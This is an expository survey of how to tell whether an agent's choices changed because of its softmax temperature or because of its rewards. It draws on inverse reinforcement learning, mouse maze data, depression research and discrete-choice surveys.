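Some learners do reveal the absolute size of their rewards. Guo and colleagues call the task of estimating rewards from a learner's choices the *inverse bandit* problem. For a UCB agent, they look at the last time the agent tried an inferior option B before going back to its favourite, A. B's estimate plus bonus was slightly higher than A's at that moment, and A's was higher soon afterwards, so the difference between the estimates must be close to the difference between the bonuses. If the agent had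 tried A 900 times and B 100 times, with T = 1,000, the bonuses were 0.12 and 0.37, so A is better by about 0.25.

This works because the bonus is a known amount of reward, so an observer can measure the gaps against it. Guo and colleagues note that an observer who doesn't know the constant in the bonus can recover the gaps only up to a common scale. Such an observer could learn that one option's gap is twice another's, but not the size of either. An agent whose rewards and bonus both doubled would make the same choices, so an unknown constant plays the same role as an unknown λ.

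*Successive elimination* reveals the reward gap between options even more clearly. An agent using this rule tries all remaining options in turn and permanently drops one when the evidence against it is strong enough. Worse options are dropped sooner, so the timing of a drop indicates the size of the gap. An observer using a softmax model would infer that the agent was indifferent for a long time and then suddenly developed an absolute aversion to the dropped option.

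Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any method can achieve. For every problem in which the average rewards lie between 1/4 and 3/4, there is a similar problem such that, on at least one of the two, the expected error for an inferior option i is at least

(1/16) · min( 1, 1/√E[n_i] )

where E[n_i] is the expected number of times the agent tries that option. The observer can't know much more about an option than the agent itself found out. Their own methods come within a logarithmic factor of this limit. But an efficient learner tries inferior options only about log T times in total. Going from a thousand choices to a million doubles log T, which lowers the limit by just 29%. In a problem with two options, the best achievable error is inversely proportional to the square root of the reward that the learner gives up by exploring. A learner that wastes less therefore teaches the observer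 less.

Petriconi and colleagues aim to recover what the agent currently believes about the rewards, which may be wrong. They study agents that pick option a with probability

q_a = v( (μ_a − κ)/σ_a )

where v is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and κ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Such a rule closely approximates Thompson sampling. Reversing it gives the agent's estimated gap:

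μ_A − μ_B = σ_A · v⁻¹(q_A) − σ_B · v⁻¹(q_B)

Suppose v is Φ and the agent chooses A 80% of the time. If both uncertainties are 0.5, the gap is 0.84. If both later fall to 0.25 and the agent still chooses A 80% of the time, the gap is 0.42. A softmax observer would see no change, although the agent now thinks A is only half as far ahead.

The calculation fails once the agent has nearly settled on one option. Moving from 50% to 51% changes Φ⁻¹ by 0.025, while moving from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.27, so the same error in estimating a probability causes an error in Φ⁻¹ about eleven times as large. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only the rounds in which the agent picks something other than its overall favourite and both options still have a reasonable probability. In their simulations with four options, the share of such rounds fell towards zero as the agents learned. Waiting for more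 data doesn't help, because the later choices contain almost no information about the gaps. An auditor who wants a baseline for an agent's rewards should collect it while the agent is still exploring.

The observer also needs probabilities but sees only single choices. If the agent updates its beliefs only after each batch of choices, the observer can estimate the probabilities from the frequencies within a batch. Petriconi and colleagues tried batches of 500 to 2,000 choices. Larger batches give more accurate frequencies, but the agent learns less often. Their method also tolerates some error about the agent's rule. When they used the wrong S-shaped function, the recovered gaps were off by a limited amount.

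### Inferring a reward from the agent's updates

An observer can also study how the policy changes from one stage of training to the next. Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, credit Jacq and colleagues with proposing this setting, called *learning from a learner*, in 2019. Jacq and colleagues assumed an entropy-regularised learner whose policy improves at every step. Ramponi and colleagues wanted to allow for learners that sometimes get worse, so they assume only that the learner adjusts its policy in the direction that would raise its expected reward fastest:

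change in policy parameters = learning rate × gradient of expected reward

The observer looks for the reward function whose gradients best match the changes. In a grid world with five kinds of terrain, this method recovered the relative value of each terrain from several kinds of learner, including some that don't follow gradients.

The scale of the reward is again ambiguous, because an observer can recover only the product of the reward and the learning rate from the updates. Doubling the reward doubles the gradient, and halving the learning rate cancels this. When the learning rate is unknown, Ramponi and colleagues estimate it along with the reward, and they rescale the recovered and true rewards before comparing them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* instead assumes that the observer knows the learning rate and that it is small enough for the observer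 to pool several consecutive journeys as if a single policy had produced them.

Engineers often reduce the learning rate during training. An observer who assumes a constant rate would interpret the smaller updates as a shrinking reward. But the agent's choices usually become more concentrated as it learns, and an observer who fits a softmax model with a fixed temperature would interpret this as a growing reward. If the inferences from updates and from choices disagree in this way, an observer has good reason to doubt the assumed learning rate, the assumed temperature, or both.

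### The rules compared

In the table, we assume that the observer fits a softmax model at a constant temperature and that the agent's true rewards stay the same in every row except the one on automatic tuning.

| Rule | What changes | What the observer infers | What would expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | ε falls | The best action's lead grows by the same factor everywhere | Equal log-odds whatever the stakes; choices that switch in one step |
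| Softmax with lapses | The lapse rate falls | Some rewards grow more than others | Absurd options keep a minimum share |
| Thompson sampling | Uncertainty shrinks unevenly | Relative changes, even reversals | Choices are erratic only for unfamiliar options |
| Upper confidence bound | Bonuses shrink | The favourite's lead grows | The same history gives the same choice; the agent tries any new option at once |
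| Automatic temperature tuning | All rewards grow and λ follows | No change | λ rises in the training log |
| Softmax with learning | Estimates approach the true rewards | Uniform growth or a relative change | The change stops when the agent gets no feedback |

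## Models that let the reward change over time

A mouse that enters a maze thirsty wants water until it has drunk, and then it wants to go home. Describing this behaviour requires a reward that changes over time. Researchers use several restrictions on how the reward can change, because a reward that could take any value at each step would fit any behaviour.

### Smoothly changing weights

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, build the reward at time t from a few fixed maps of the animal's surroundings:

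r_t(s) = w_1,t · u_1(s) + … + w_K,t · u_K(s)

Each map u_k gives a reward for being in each place, and only the weights w change over time. The weights follow a random walk that makes large jumps unlikely. On a grid of 25 squares over 50 steps, two maps and their weights have 150 free numbers, compared with 1,250 for an unrestricted reward.

The data came from mice that roamed a dark maze with 127 locations for seven hours. For ten mice kept short of water, the researchers selected 200 similar journeys and found two reward maps, one with reward at the water port and the other with reward at home. The weight on the water map started high and fell, and home became the more rewarding place after about six seconds. For ten mice that did not need water, one of the maps had reward in many parts of the maze but not at home. For both groups, the model predicted held-out journeys much better than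 methods with a fixed reward.

The model has no temperature parameter. Ashwood and colleagues explain that the size of the weights has the same effect, since larger weights make choices less random. So the weights measure reward divided by the temperature, λ. A change of temperature would multiply both weights by the same factor, so it can't explain why the thirsty mice turned from water to home, but it could explain part of the change in either weight. For example, if the weight on home quadrupled while λ halved, the reward for being at home only doubled.

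### Switches between a few rewards

Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, assume instead that an animal switches abruptly between K fixed rewards, which they call intentions:

r_t(s, a) = r_z(s, a), where z is the intention active at time t

Hierarchical inverse Q-learning models an animal that switches between intentions, each with its own reward. The chance of switching to another intention depends only on the current one. The method alternates between estimating which intention was active at each step and fitting a reward to each intention. It assumes the animal is Boltzmann-rational, with λ fixed at 1.

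On the same maze data, this method predicted the mice better than the smooth model did, and the researchers concluded that intentions change in steps. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. In their simulation, their method still did better when both methods were limited to a single fixed reward, so some of its advantage does not come from switching. The smooth model also fits one path of weights to all the journeys together, so that path would be gradual even if every mouse switched abruptly but at a different moment.

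A second dataset shows how exploration can end up inside the reward. Nine mice chose between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the water moved to the other spout once a mouse was choosing well. The fitted model had three intentions:

| Intention | After a success | After a failure | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Usually stays | Usually switches | 86% |
| Disengaged | Usually stays | Picks about evenly | 64% |
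| Exploration | Usually switches | Usually switches | 56% |

"Disengaged" and "exploration" are each fitted as a separate reward, although the names suggest randomness. A higher temperature would shrink a Boltzmann-rational agent's log-odds after successes and after failures by the same factor, and it could never reverse a preference, so a single rise in temperature can't explain either one. A temperature that rose only after failures could still account for the disengaged mice.

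The method would also allow two intentions whose rewards differed only in size. An animal that alternated between two temperatures would then seem to alternate between wanting water a lot and wanting it a little.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Nonparametric Spatio-Temporal Subgoal Modeling* (Šošić, Zoubir and colleagues, 2018) gives two reasons why the policy of a rational, fully informed agent in a stable environment can seem to change: either its reward changes, or its decisions depend on something missing from the state. If the agent is noisy, as in the model the paper goes on to fit, a change of temperature is a third possible reason. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (2025) deals with the first two by letting an animal's choices depend on its past as well as on a switching reward.

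### Few switches or few features

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, study entropy-regularised agents with λ = 1 and a finite horizon. They look for the reward path that reproduces the policy while changing as few times as possible from one step to the next, without fixing the number of rewards in advance.

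Their algorithm works backwards from the last step. It extends an interval for as long as a single constant reward can explain the policy, then starts a new interval. This greedy procedure provably finds the smallest possible number of switches. In a simulation with 25 squares, 50 steps and five true switches, it found all five from the exact policy. From estimated policies it needed an enormous amount of data:

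| Journeys observed | Average number of switches found |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 |

With less data, the algorithm errs towards too few switches, because a simpler path then fits within the sampling error.

Their other restriction is that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, as in the smooth model, but the weights can change arbitrarily fast. If the rewards for each step are the columns of a matrix, having few features means the matrix has low rank. Minimising rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the matrix's singular values, a standard substitute.

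They tested the result by moving the agent to new grids with obstacles or sticky squares. Rewards from the low-rank method predicted behaviour there almost as well as the true rewards did, and better than rewards from the smooth model. However, the smooth model had far fewer journeys to learn from because it couldn't handle as many.

### Preferences that drift by a limited amount

People's judgements of AI responses also change. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, study preference data collected over time, in which a person compares two responses, a and a′, to a prompt x:

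P(a preferred at time t) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( r(x, a′, t) − r(x, a, t) ) )

This is a softmax choice between two options with λ = 1. The reward may change suddenly or gradually, but the total movement of the best policy's parameters θ_t, summed over all time steps, must stay below a budget B. The training method gives older comparisons less weight. With a factor of 0.95 per time step, a comparison from 50 steps ago counts about 8% as much as a new one. Like λ, the KL coefficient κ (τ in the paper's notation) stays fixed. It sets the strength of the penalty for moving the trained model away from its starting policy.

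Son and colleagues prove that, for a simple class of policies, the loss from imperfect learning shrinks at least as fast as √B/n^(1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data. In experiments with the language model Llama 2, simulated raters switched from one set of preferences to another. When most preferences flipped shortly before the end, the method identified the preferred response up to 20 percentage points more often than standard training, which treats old and new data alike.

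That measure of success depends only on which response is preferred, so a uniform rescaling would not change it. The synthetic test also didn't include a rescaling, because the true parameters turned through 90 degrees while keeping the same length.

### Where annealing goes

None of these models estimates a path for the temperature. If the rewards stay fixed and λ falls, the fitted reward has to absorb the change. In a one-off choice, this is what each restriction makes of it:

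| Restriction | How annealing appears |
|---|---|
| Smooth weights | All the weights grow by the same factor |
| K switching rewards | The agent switches between larger and smaller copies of one reward |
| Fewest switches | The reward switches at every change of temperature |
| Low rank | One feature explains everything, with a growing weight |
| Drift budget | The parameters move away from zero and use up the budget |

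Steady cooling over 50 steps fits one of Shehab and colleagues' two restrictions but not the other. It takes 49 switches, the largest number possible, but the rewards are all multiples of one another, so they have the lowest possible rank. The drift budget doesn't distinguish a change of temperature from a change of reward. If the starting policy is uniform, doubling every reward (equivalent to halving the temperature) moves the parameters exactly as far as rotating them by 60 degrees.

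Assuming that the reward changes smoothly doesn't rule out annealing, because annealing is usually smooth too. Suppose an agent's weights are 2 and 1, and its temperature halves over 50 steps. The fitted weights rise to 4 and 2, by an average of 0.04 and 0.02 per step. The random walk in the simulation by Ashwood and colleagues had a typical step of 0.09, so cooling at this rate would look like ordinary movement in the reward.

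To avoid the problem of scale, Šošić and colleagues rescale the action values in the softmax rule so that, in each state, the worst action has a value of 0 and the best a value of 1. Multiplying every reward by the same number then has no effect on the predicted choices. But the log-odds of the best action over the worst are then 1/λ in every state, however much their original values differ. If λ could vary by date, this rescaling would make uniform growth in reward look like cooling, just as requiring weights to add up to 1 does.

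### Length and direction

A fitted path of weights still contains usable information about the reward. Treat the weights at each date as an arrow. Its length depends on both reward and temperature, but a change of temperature can't alter its direction. Suppose the weights on a water map and a home map are as follows:

| Date | Water | Home | Length | Angle from the water axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
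| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3.2 | 18° |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 6.3 | 18° |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.3 | 72° |

Only the length changes between the first two dates, so either the animal's softmax temperature fell or all its rewards grew by the same factor. The direction changes between the second and third dates, so the reward for water fell relative to the reward for home.

The angle depends on the units of the maps. Halving every reward on the water map and doubling its weights would change all the angles in the table, even though the resulting rewards would be the same. The units don't affect whether the direction changed between two dates. For rewards on individual options, such as A, B and C, the analyst should first subtract the average, because otherwise adding the same constant to every option would look like a change of direction.

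Once the direction of the weight vector has changed, the change in its length depends on the units and doesn't measure a change of temperature. From the first date to the third, the length doubles in the original units. In the new units, the weights go from 6 and 1 to 4 and 6, and the length grows by only 19%.

Sampling error affects the direction of the weight vector most when the vector is short. If each weight has a standard error of 0.2, the direction is uncertain by more than 20 degrees for a vector of length 0.5, but by only about 3 degrees for one of length 4. An agent that starts out very random and becomes less so may therefore seem to settle on a goal when only the precision of the estimate has improved.

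### When the split fails

In sequential problems, the split between temperature and reward works only if the fitted model gives the agent the right expectations about its future. Ashwood and colleagues model the agent as if it expected its current reward to last forever. Under that assumption, cooling multiplies all the weights by the same factor if the agent is entropy-regularised and doesn't expect its temperature to fall. Shehab and colleagues instead study agents that know how their rewards will change.

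The estimated change in reward depends on whether the model assumes that the agent foresees the change. Take the earlier agent that can have a reward of 1 now or wait and choose between 1 and 0, with γ = 0.9. Its temperature falls unexpectedly from 1 to 0.5 between the two steps. It takes the immediate reward 45% of the time and, after waiting, picks the better option 88% of the time. A model without foresight fits these figures with a weight on reward of 1 at the first step and 2 at the second, which is correct. A model with foresight fits them equally well with weights of 1.73 and 2, a rise of only 15%.

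If the agent does expect its temperature to fall, fitting a model that leaves out this foresight can produce a false change in the direction of the reward, such as the spurious dislike of waiting described earlier.

The kind of softmax agent also matters. In the example with eight useless buttons, cooling from λ = 1 to 0.25 reversed an entropy-regularised agent's preference for the room. The switching model of Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues assumes a Boltzmann-rational agent, so to explain the reversal, the reward for entering the room would have to fall from 1.08 above the alternative to 1.92 below it.

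As with a fixed reward, behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined at every date. Two fitted rewards may point in different directions only because the algorithm chose these numbers differently. Restricting the reward to a few maps of places removes much of this freedom. Without such a restriction, the analyst should count a difference only if no choice of the free numbers could remove it.

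### Comparing four explanations

An auditor can set four models against each other: nothing changes; only the temperature changes; only the direction of the reward changes; or both change. A small simulation shows what the comparison can find. Each simulated agent makes 100 one-off choices among A, B and C in each of three months:

- The constant agent has rewards of 2, 1 and 0 and λ = 1 throughout.
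- The cooling agent has the same rewards, while λ falls from 2 to 1 to 0.5.
- The turning agent stays at λ = 1, and its rewards go from 2, 1, 0 to 1.73, 1.73, 0 and then to 1, 2, 0. After subtracting the average, these rewards all have the same length.
- The mixed agent has the turning agent's rewards and the cooling agent's temperatures.
- The growing agent stays at λ = 2, and its rewards go from 2, 1, 0 to 4, 2, 0 and then to 8, 4, 0.

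The table gives each model's misfit, which is twice the gap between its log-likelihood and the log-likelihood of a model that matches every share exactly. The counts are expected values, so the counts in a real sample would vary around them.

| Agent | Nothing changes (2 parameters) | Temperature only (4) | Direction only (4) | Both (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cooling | 36 | 0 | 27 | 0 |
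| Turning | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 77 | 20 | 27 | 0 |
| Growing | 36 | 0 | 27 | 0 |

The model with both changes always fits, because it has as many parameters as there are independent shares. To allow for that, the auditor can add a penalty of 5.7 (the logarithm of the 300 choices) per parameter and choose the model with the lowest total. This is the Bayesian information criterion, which Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues also used to choose the number of intentions. It gives the correct model for each of the first four agents, but wrongly gives "temperature only" for the growing agent.

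No amount of data would correct this, because the growing agent and the cooling agent choose each option with the same probability. The mixed agent likewise matches an agent that stays at λ = 1 and has rewards of (1, 0.5, 0), then (1.73, 1.73, 0), then (2, 4, 0). More data would help tell apart any other pair of these agents.

The comparison can also pick "both" when only the reward has changed. If A's reward alone rises from 2 to 4 at a constant temperature, the vector r/λ changes direction and more than doubles in length, so the comparison would pick "both". The labels are reliable only if the auditor takes "temperature" to mean the length of r/λ.

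### Does simplicity decide?

Shehab and colleagues appeal to Occam's razor in favour of rewards that rarely switch, and the penalty in the simulation also favours simplicity. Simplicity is a reasonable basis for choosing among models that make different predictions, but not for choosing between the cooling agent and the growing one, since each needs one fixed reward and one number per month. Writing the schedule as a formula doesn't help either, because "λ falls as 1/log t" and "the rewards grow as log t" are about equally short.

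Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, make a much more general argument. They describe an agent by a reward and a *planner*, which is any rule that turns a reward into a policy. Without assumptions about the planner, any reward fits any policy. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and show that three absurd pairs are among the simplest that fit:

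- a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy, with a reward of zero;
- a planner that grabs the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the agent in fact does;
- a planner that seeks the lowest immediate reward, with the previous reward negated.

A program can construct each of these from the policy in a few extra lines. No planner and reward that fit the policy can be much shorter than it, because running the planner on the reward reproduces the policy. By the same reasoning, any sensible pair has a counterpart of about the same complexity, with the opposite reward and a planner that pursues the opposite of its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify all the person's biases. If they are right, preferring the simplest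 pair would favour an absurd account over the realistic one.

They regard rescaling the reward as harmless, and their agents choose without randomness, but the argument also applies to temperature. Turning (r, λ) into (2r, 2λ) takes two multiplications, so the two descriptions have nearly the same length. The negated twin also has a counterpart, since a softmax rule with rewards of −r and a temperature of −λ gives the same choices as one with r and λ. We rule it out by requiring λ to be positive, though no observed choice supports that requirement.

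One objection is that similar reasoning would seem to show that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the universe's initial conditions, yet few people conclude that physicists have no grounds for their laws. Armstrong and Mindermann also acknowledge that the theorems depend on what counts as a reasonable programming language. Neither point helps an auditor tell a change of temperature from a change of reward, because the two accounts predict the same choices and differ by a single factor.

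Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions that can't be learned from behaviour. When the agent is a person, these are judgements about what counts as roughly rational, but some can be known facts when the agent is software. For example, if a training log records λ, the auditor can tell whether a longer arrow means a lower temperature or larger rewards.

Knowing that the task stayed constant can also rule out a change of reward, but only if the agent's reward is the task's reward. This holds for a planning program that reads its reward from a file, but it may not hold for a trained network, which could come to pursue something other than what its training rewarded. An auditor looking for goal drift therefore can't assume that it holds.

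Without a log or a known reward, the auditor can rely only on prior judgement. Someone who thought cooling was nine times as likely as uniform growth before seeing any choices should still think so afterwards, because both hypotheses predicted those choices equally well.

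## Evidence from human choice: wanting less or choosing more randomly

Many people with depression have *anhedonia*, a loss of interest or pleasure in things they used to enjoy. In experiments, rewards often influence their choices less than they influence other people's. They may want the rewards less, or they may want them just as much but choose more randomly. Survey researchers face the same problem when people begin to answer less consistently after a dozen questions. The respondents' preferences may have changed, or they may just be tired.

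### Measuring sensitivity to reward

Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, reanalysed 392 sessions in which 313 people performed the same task. In each trial, a face on a screen showed a long or a short mouth for a tenth of a second, and the person pressed one of two keys to report which it was. The mouths differed in length by only a millimetre or two. A correct answer earned money 75% of the time for one length, called rich, and 30% of the time for the other, called lean, but nobody told the participants this. Pressing the rich key when in doubt earned more money, and healthy people tended to develop a bias towards it over 300 trials. People with anhedonia generally developed less of a bias.

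In the model, the person keeps an estimate Q of the reward for each key and mouth, and updates it after each try:

new Q = old Q + α · (ρ · r − old Q)

Here r is 1 if the answer earned money and 0 if it didn't, and α is the learning rate (ε in the paper). The *reward sensitivity* ρ is how much the money is worth to that person. The person then chooses by softmax over Q plus a bonus g (γ in the paper) for the key that the instructions call for. The bonus reflects how well the person sees the mouth and follows instructions.

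The model has no separate temperature. Huys and colleagues explain that an inverse temperature, 1/λ, could replace ρ exactly, so this task can't distinguish a person who cares less about reward from one who explores more.

The substitution is exact only because the model also lets g take any value. Suppose g and ρ are both 2, λ is 1, and the person has learned the rewards but can't tell which mouth's rewards apply. Averaged over the two mouths, the rich key is rewarded 37.5% of the time and the lean key 15%, so the rich key is worth 0.225ρ more. The bias in the table is the average log-odds of pressing the rich key.

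| What changes | Correct on the rich mouth | Correct on the lean mouth | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92% | 82% | 0.45 |
| Reward sensitivity halves | 90% | 86% | 0.225 |
| Temperature doubles | 77% | 68% | 0.225 |

Both changes halve the bias, but only the higher temperature makes the person much less accurate. An experimenter who knew that g had stayed the same could therefore tell the two changes apart. But the model estimates g for each person, so it would give the person in the last row a g of 1 and a ρ of 1. Someone with poor eyesight and a weak interest in money would produce the same choices.

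### Separating reward sensitivity from learning rate

Huys and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether anhedonia reduces reward sensitivity or slows learning. Reward sensitivity sets the level that Q eventually reaches, while the learning rate sets how quickly it gets there. If every try earns money and Q starts at zero, then after n tries

Q = ρ · ( 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ )

For small n this is close to ραn, so early choices reveal little more than the product of ρ and α. A person with ρ = 2 and α = 0.01 has a Q of 0.19 after ten tries, and a person with ρ = 1 and α = 0.02 has a Q of 0.18. After 150 tries, the values are 1.56 and 0.95.

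Even with 300 trials per session, the estimates of reward sensitivity and learning rate traded off against each other (correlation −0.41). But people with higher scores on an anhedonia questionnaire had lower reward sensitivity, and the scores showed no significant relation to learning rate. To check that the fitting procedure hadn't created this pattern, the researchers repeated the analysis on 70 artificial datasets. The link with reward sensitivity remained in most of them (median p-value 0.04), while the median p-value for learning rate was 0.71.

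In the comparison between patients and healthy people, a difference in reward sensitivity explained the depressed group better than a difference in learning rate did, by a factor of at least 20. But neither explanation did much better than assuming no difference between the groups. The study is therefore good evidence that ρ/λ falls as reported anhedonia rises, but weaker evidence about the diagnosis of depression.

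### The case for noisier choice

Robinson and Chase (2017), in *Learning and Choice in Mood Disorders*, cite this analysis as evidence that anhedonia raises the temperature. Huys and colleagues had described the result as lower reward sensitivity. Both descriptions fit the data because the model estimates only the ratio of reward sensitivity to temperature. A reader who saw just the two summaries could easily think they reported different findings.

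Robinson and Chase have some independent reasons to suspect noise. Depressed and healthy people generally rate sweet tastes as about equally pleasant, which is surprising if depression makes rewards less enjoyable. (Huys and colleagues would reply that ρ measures how much past rewards influence choice, and a person might enjoy a reward that doesn't influence their later choices.) Three studies of response times also found that depressed people accumulate evidence more slowly, with no sign that they are less cautious. The participants were judging arrows and colours rather than choosing between rewards, so a loss of interest in rewards doesn't obviously explain the slowing.

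Noise can also distort estimates of other preferences. Robinson and Chase simulated 10,000 people choosing between a certain $0.50 and an even chance of $1. Attitude to risk strongly affected how often they gambled at low temperatures, but much less at high ones. For example, someone who values money by its square root takes the gamble 11% of the time at a temperature (λ) of 0.1 and 45% at a temperature of 1. If patients choose more randomly than healthy people, a researcher who ignores temperature could wrongly conclude that the patients are less averse to risk.

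They suggest testing the same people on several tasks, since a generally noisy chooser should be noisy in all of them. This works only if some of the tasks don't depend on reward, because a person who cared half as much about every reward would also seem noisy in every task that offered one. They also recommend trying other models, because a high estimated temperature may mean only that the model fits that person badly.

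### Two ways of pooling the studies

In *Reinforcement Learning in Patients With Mood and Anxiety Disorders vs Control Individuals*, Pike and Robinson (2022) combined 27 articles with 3,085 participants, 1,242 of whom had depression, anxiety or both. They first averaged the differences that the articles reported and found that inverse temperature was 0.215 standard deviations lower in patients (95% interval 0.077 to 0.354). This means the average patient chooses more randomly than about 59% of healthy people.

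They then tried a new method based on simulation:

1. Take the best model from each article, with the estimates for each participant.
2. Use it to simulate that participant's choices on five standard tasks.
3. Fit one common set of models to all the simulated choices.
4. Average the resulting estimates, giving more weight to models that fit better, and compare patients with healthy people.

The difference in inverse temperature shrank to 0.003 standard deviations. The largest difference was now in how fast people learned from punishment, with patients 0.107 standard deviations faster.

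The discrepancy could have several causes. Only 19 of the 27 articles estimated a temperature, so the conventional average left out the other eight. The articles also used different tasks and models, and an estimated temperature reflects whatever its model leaves out, including lapses of attention and strategies that don't involve learning. The simulation uses the same tasks and models for everyone.

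But the near-zero result may partly come from the method. Pike and Robinson found that the method recovered differences in sensitivity poorly and generally underestimated effects. They also found a larger link with inverse temperature when they controlled for study quality. The simulated choices also reproduce the original models' mistakes. If an article's model treated a patient's strategy as noise, the simulated patient chooses noisily instead of following the strategy.

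The reported interval around 0.003 runs from 0.002 to 0.004, which is far too narrow for 3,085 people. Sampling error alone would give a margin of about 0.07 either way. The interval is so narrow because the method generates millions of simulated observations.

Neither method separates temperature from reward sensitivity. Pike and Robinson acknowledge that their inverse temperature mixes noise, exploration and sensitivity to outcomes, but they still tentatively conclude that patients don't dislike bad outcomes more than other people do. The estimates can't show this, because patients who disliked bad outcomes more and also chose more randomly could have the same inverse temperature as everyone else.

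### Tired survey respondents

In *Use of the logit scaling approach to test for rank-order and fatigue*, Bradley and Daly (1994) studied 243 people who chose between pairs of imaginary train services for Dutch Railways. The services differed in fare, travel time, number of changes and comfort. In the first pair, one service was clearly better. The remaining pairs came in random order, and each person made 10 to 16 choices.

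Bradley and Daly fitted one set of weights to all 2,929 choices but let the scale of the weights vary with the position of the question. This extends the Swait–Louviere procedure from two datasets to many. If we attribute the changes in scale to temperature, the estimates are:

| Position of the choice | λ, relative to choices 2 and 3 |
|---|---|
| 1 (one service clearly better) | 0.32 |
| 2–3 | 1 |
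| 4–5 | 1.3 |
| 6–7 | 1.4 |
| 8–9 | 1.5 |
| 10–11 | 1.8 |
| 12–13 | 3.0 |
| 14 and later | 2.8 |

Someone who would have picked a service 90% of the time near the start would pick it only 67% of the time by the twelfth question. When Bradley and Daly repeated the analysis on simulated choices without fatigue, the scale didn't change significantly.

The trade-offs hardly changed. An hour of travel time was worth 11.60 guilders in the model with a constant scale and 11.24 in the model in the table. Bradley and Daly also fitted completely separate weights for each position and reported no significant improvement, although the improvement is significant at the 5% level. A gain of 33 log-likelihood units for 45 extra parameters gives a test statistic of 66, and the thresholds are 62 at the 5% level and 70 at the 1% level. Still, letting the scale vary gave a statistic of 108 for only seven extra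 parameters, so most of the change was in scale.

The same method did find changes in relative weights elsewhere. About 300 Stockholm bus commuters ranked nine versions of a bus service, and Bradley and Daly treated each ranking as a choice of the best of nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. Later choices were again noisier, but this time separate weights for each rank fitted significantly better. In one experiment, a model with a constant scale weighted avoiding a change of bus about the same as a 20% shorter journey. When the scale could vary, avoiding a change counted more than twice as much.

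The contrast may arise partly because the commuters' own earlier choices determined which options remained. The train survey's random order prevented this. Random order also matters for measuring fatigue. The very low temperature for the first pair shows that easy questions produce consistent answers, so a survey that put them first would seem to tire people faster than it really did.

### Do people differ in taste or in consistency?

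Both problems so far involve differences between known groups or moments. Researchers also want to know how individuals differ in ways that nothing observable explains. The usual approach, called *mixed logit*, assumes that each person has their own weights on attributes such as price and quality, and that these weights follow a bell curve across the population.

Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, argue that this misses an important pattern in which some people respond strongly to every feature and others weakly, as if they differed in temperature. Their model therefore multiplies each person's weights by a positive number that plays the role of 1/λ, and also lets the relative weights vary.

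They tested it on ten datasets about medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. On the Bayesian information criterion, a model with scale differences beat mixed logit every time. For mobile phones, the best model let people differ in scale and in their preference for having a phone at all, but gave everyone the same relative weights on the phones' features. It had 17 parameters, while the mixed logit had 45. In 68 of 80 simulated datasets, the criterion correctly identified whether scale differences were present.

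The improvement came mainly from people at the extremes. In one pizza survey, 24 of 328 people always chose the pizza with fresh ingredients when only one of the two had them, and 27 always chose the cheaper pizza. Others chose almost at random. Suppose one of two identical pizza services switches to fresh ingredients and raises its price by $4. The new model predicts that 8% of people would almost certainly choose it and 5% would almost certainly refuse it. Mixed logit predicts almost nobody in either group, although the two models predict nearly the same total demand in experiments like this.

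Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, argue that these models cannot show whether people differ in consistency, though they accept that people may. Only the weights divided by λ can be estimated from choices, so people who differ only in λ look like people whose weights all rise and fall together. A mixed logit with correlated weights can already describe that pattern. On this view, Fiebig and colleagues' model fits better because multiplying a bell curve by another random quantity produces a more flexible distribution.

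Hess and Rose tested this on 17,020 choices that 2,197 people in Denmark made between routes that differed in time and cost. When the weights followed bell curves, adding a random scale improved the fit by about 300 log-likelihood units, which earlier researchers would have taken as proof of scale differences. Hess and Rose then let the weights follow *lognormal* distributions, meaning that the logarithms of the weights follow bell curves. The product of two lognormal quantities is also lognormal, so a random scale no longer makes the distribution more flexible.

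| Weights on time and cost | Temperature | Log-likelihood | Estimated spread of log λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Same for everyone | −9,463 | None, by assumption |
| Independent | Varies | −9,326 | 1.86 |
| Correlated | Same for everyone | −9,327 | None, by assumption |
| Correlated | Varies | −9,324 | 0.12, not significantly different from zero |

The last three models fit equally well, apart from simulation error, yet one implies enormous differences in temperature and another implies none. This can happen because the last model has more parameters than the data can determine. With two weights, the data determine only three numbers: how much the logarithm of each scaled weight varies and how much the two logarithms vary together. The last model has four parameters, which are the spread of each taste, the link between the tastes and the spread of log λ.

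This seems decisive against reading the estimated scale as temperature. Fiebig and colleagues themselves state that scale differences are observationally equivalent to proportional differences in weights. Their evidence that these differences are common still stands. The simplicity of the mobile phone model is a good reason to use it for prediction, but not to think that the differences are in λ.

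Differences in relative tastes are easier to establish. In the Danish data, a model in which people differed only in scale had a log-likelihood of −10,257, far below those of the models in the table. People therefore differed in how they traded time against cost, whether or not their temperatures also differed.

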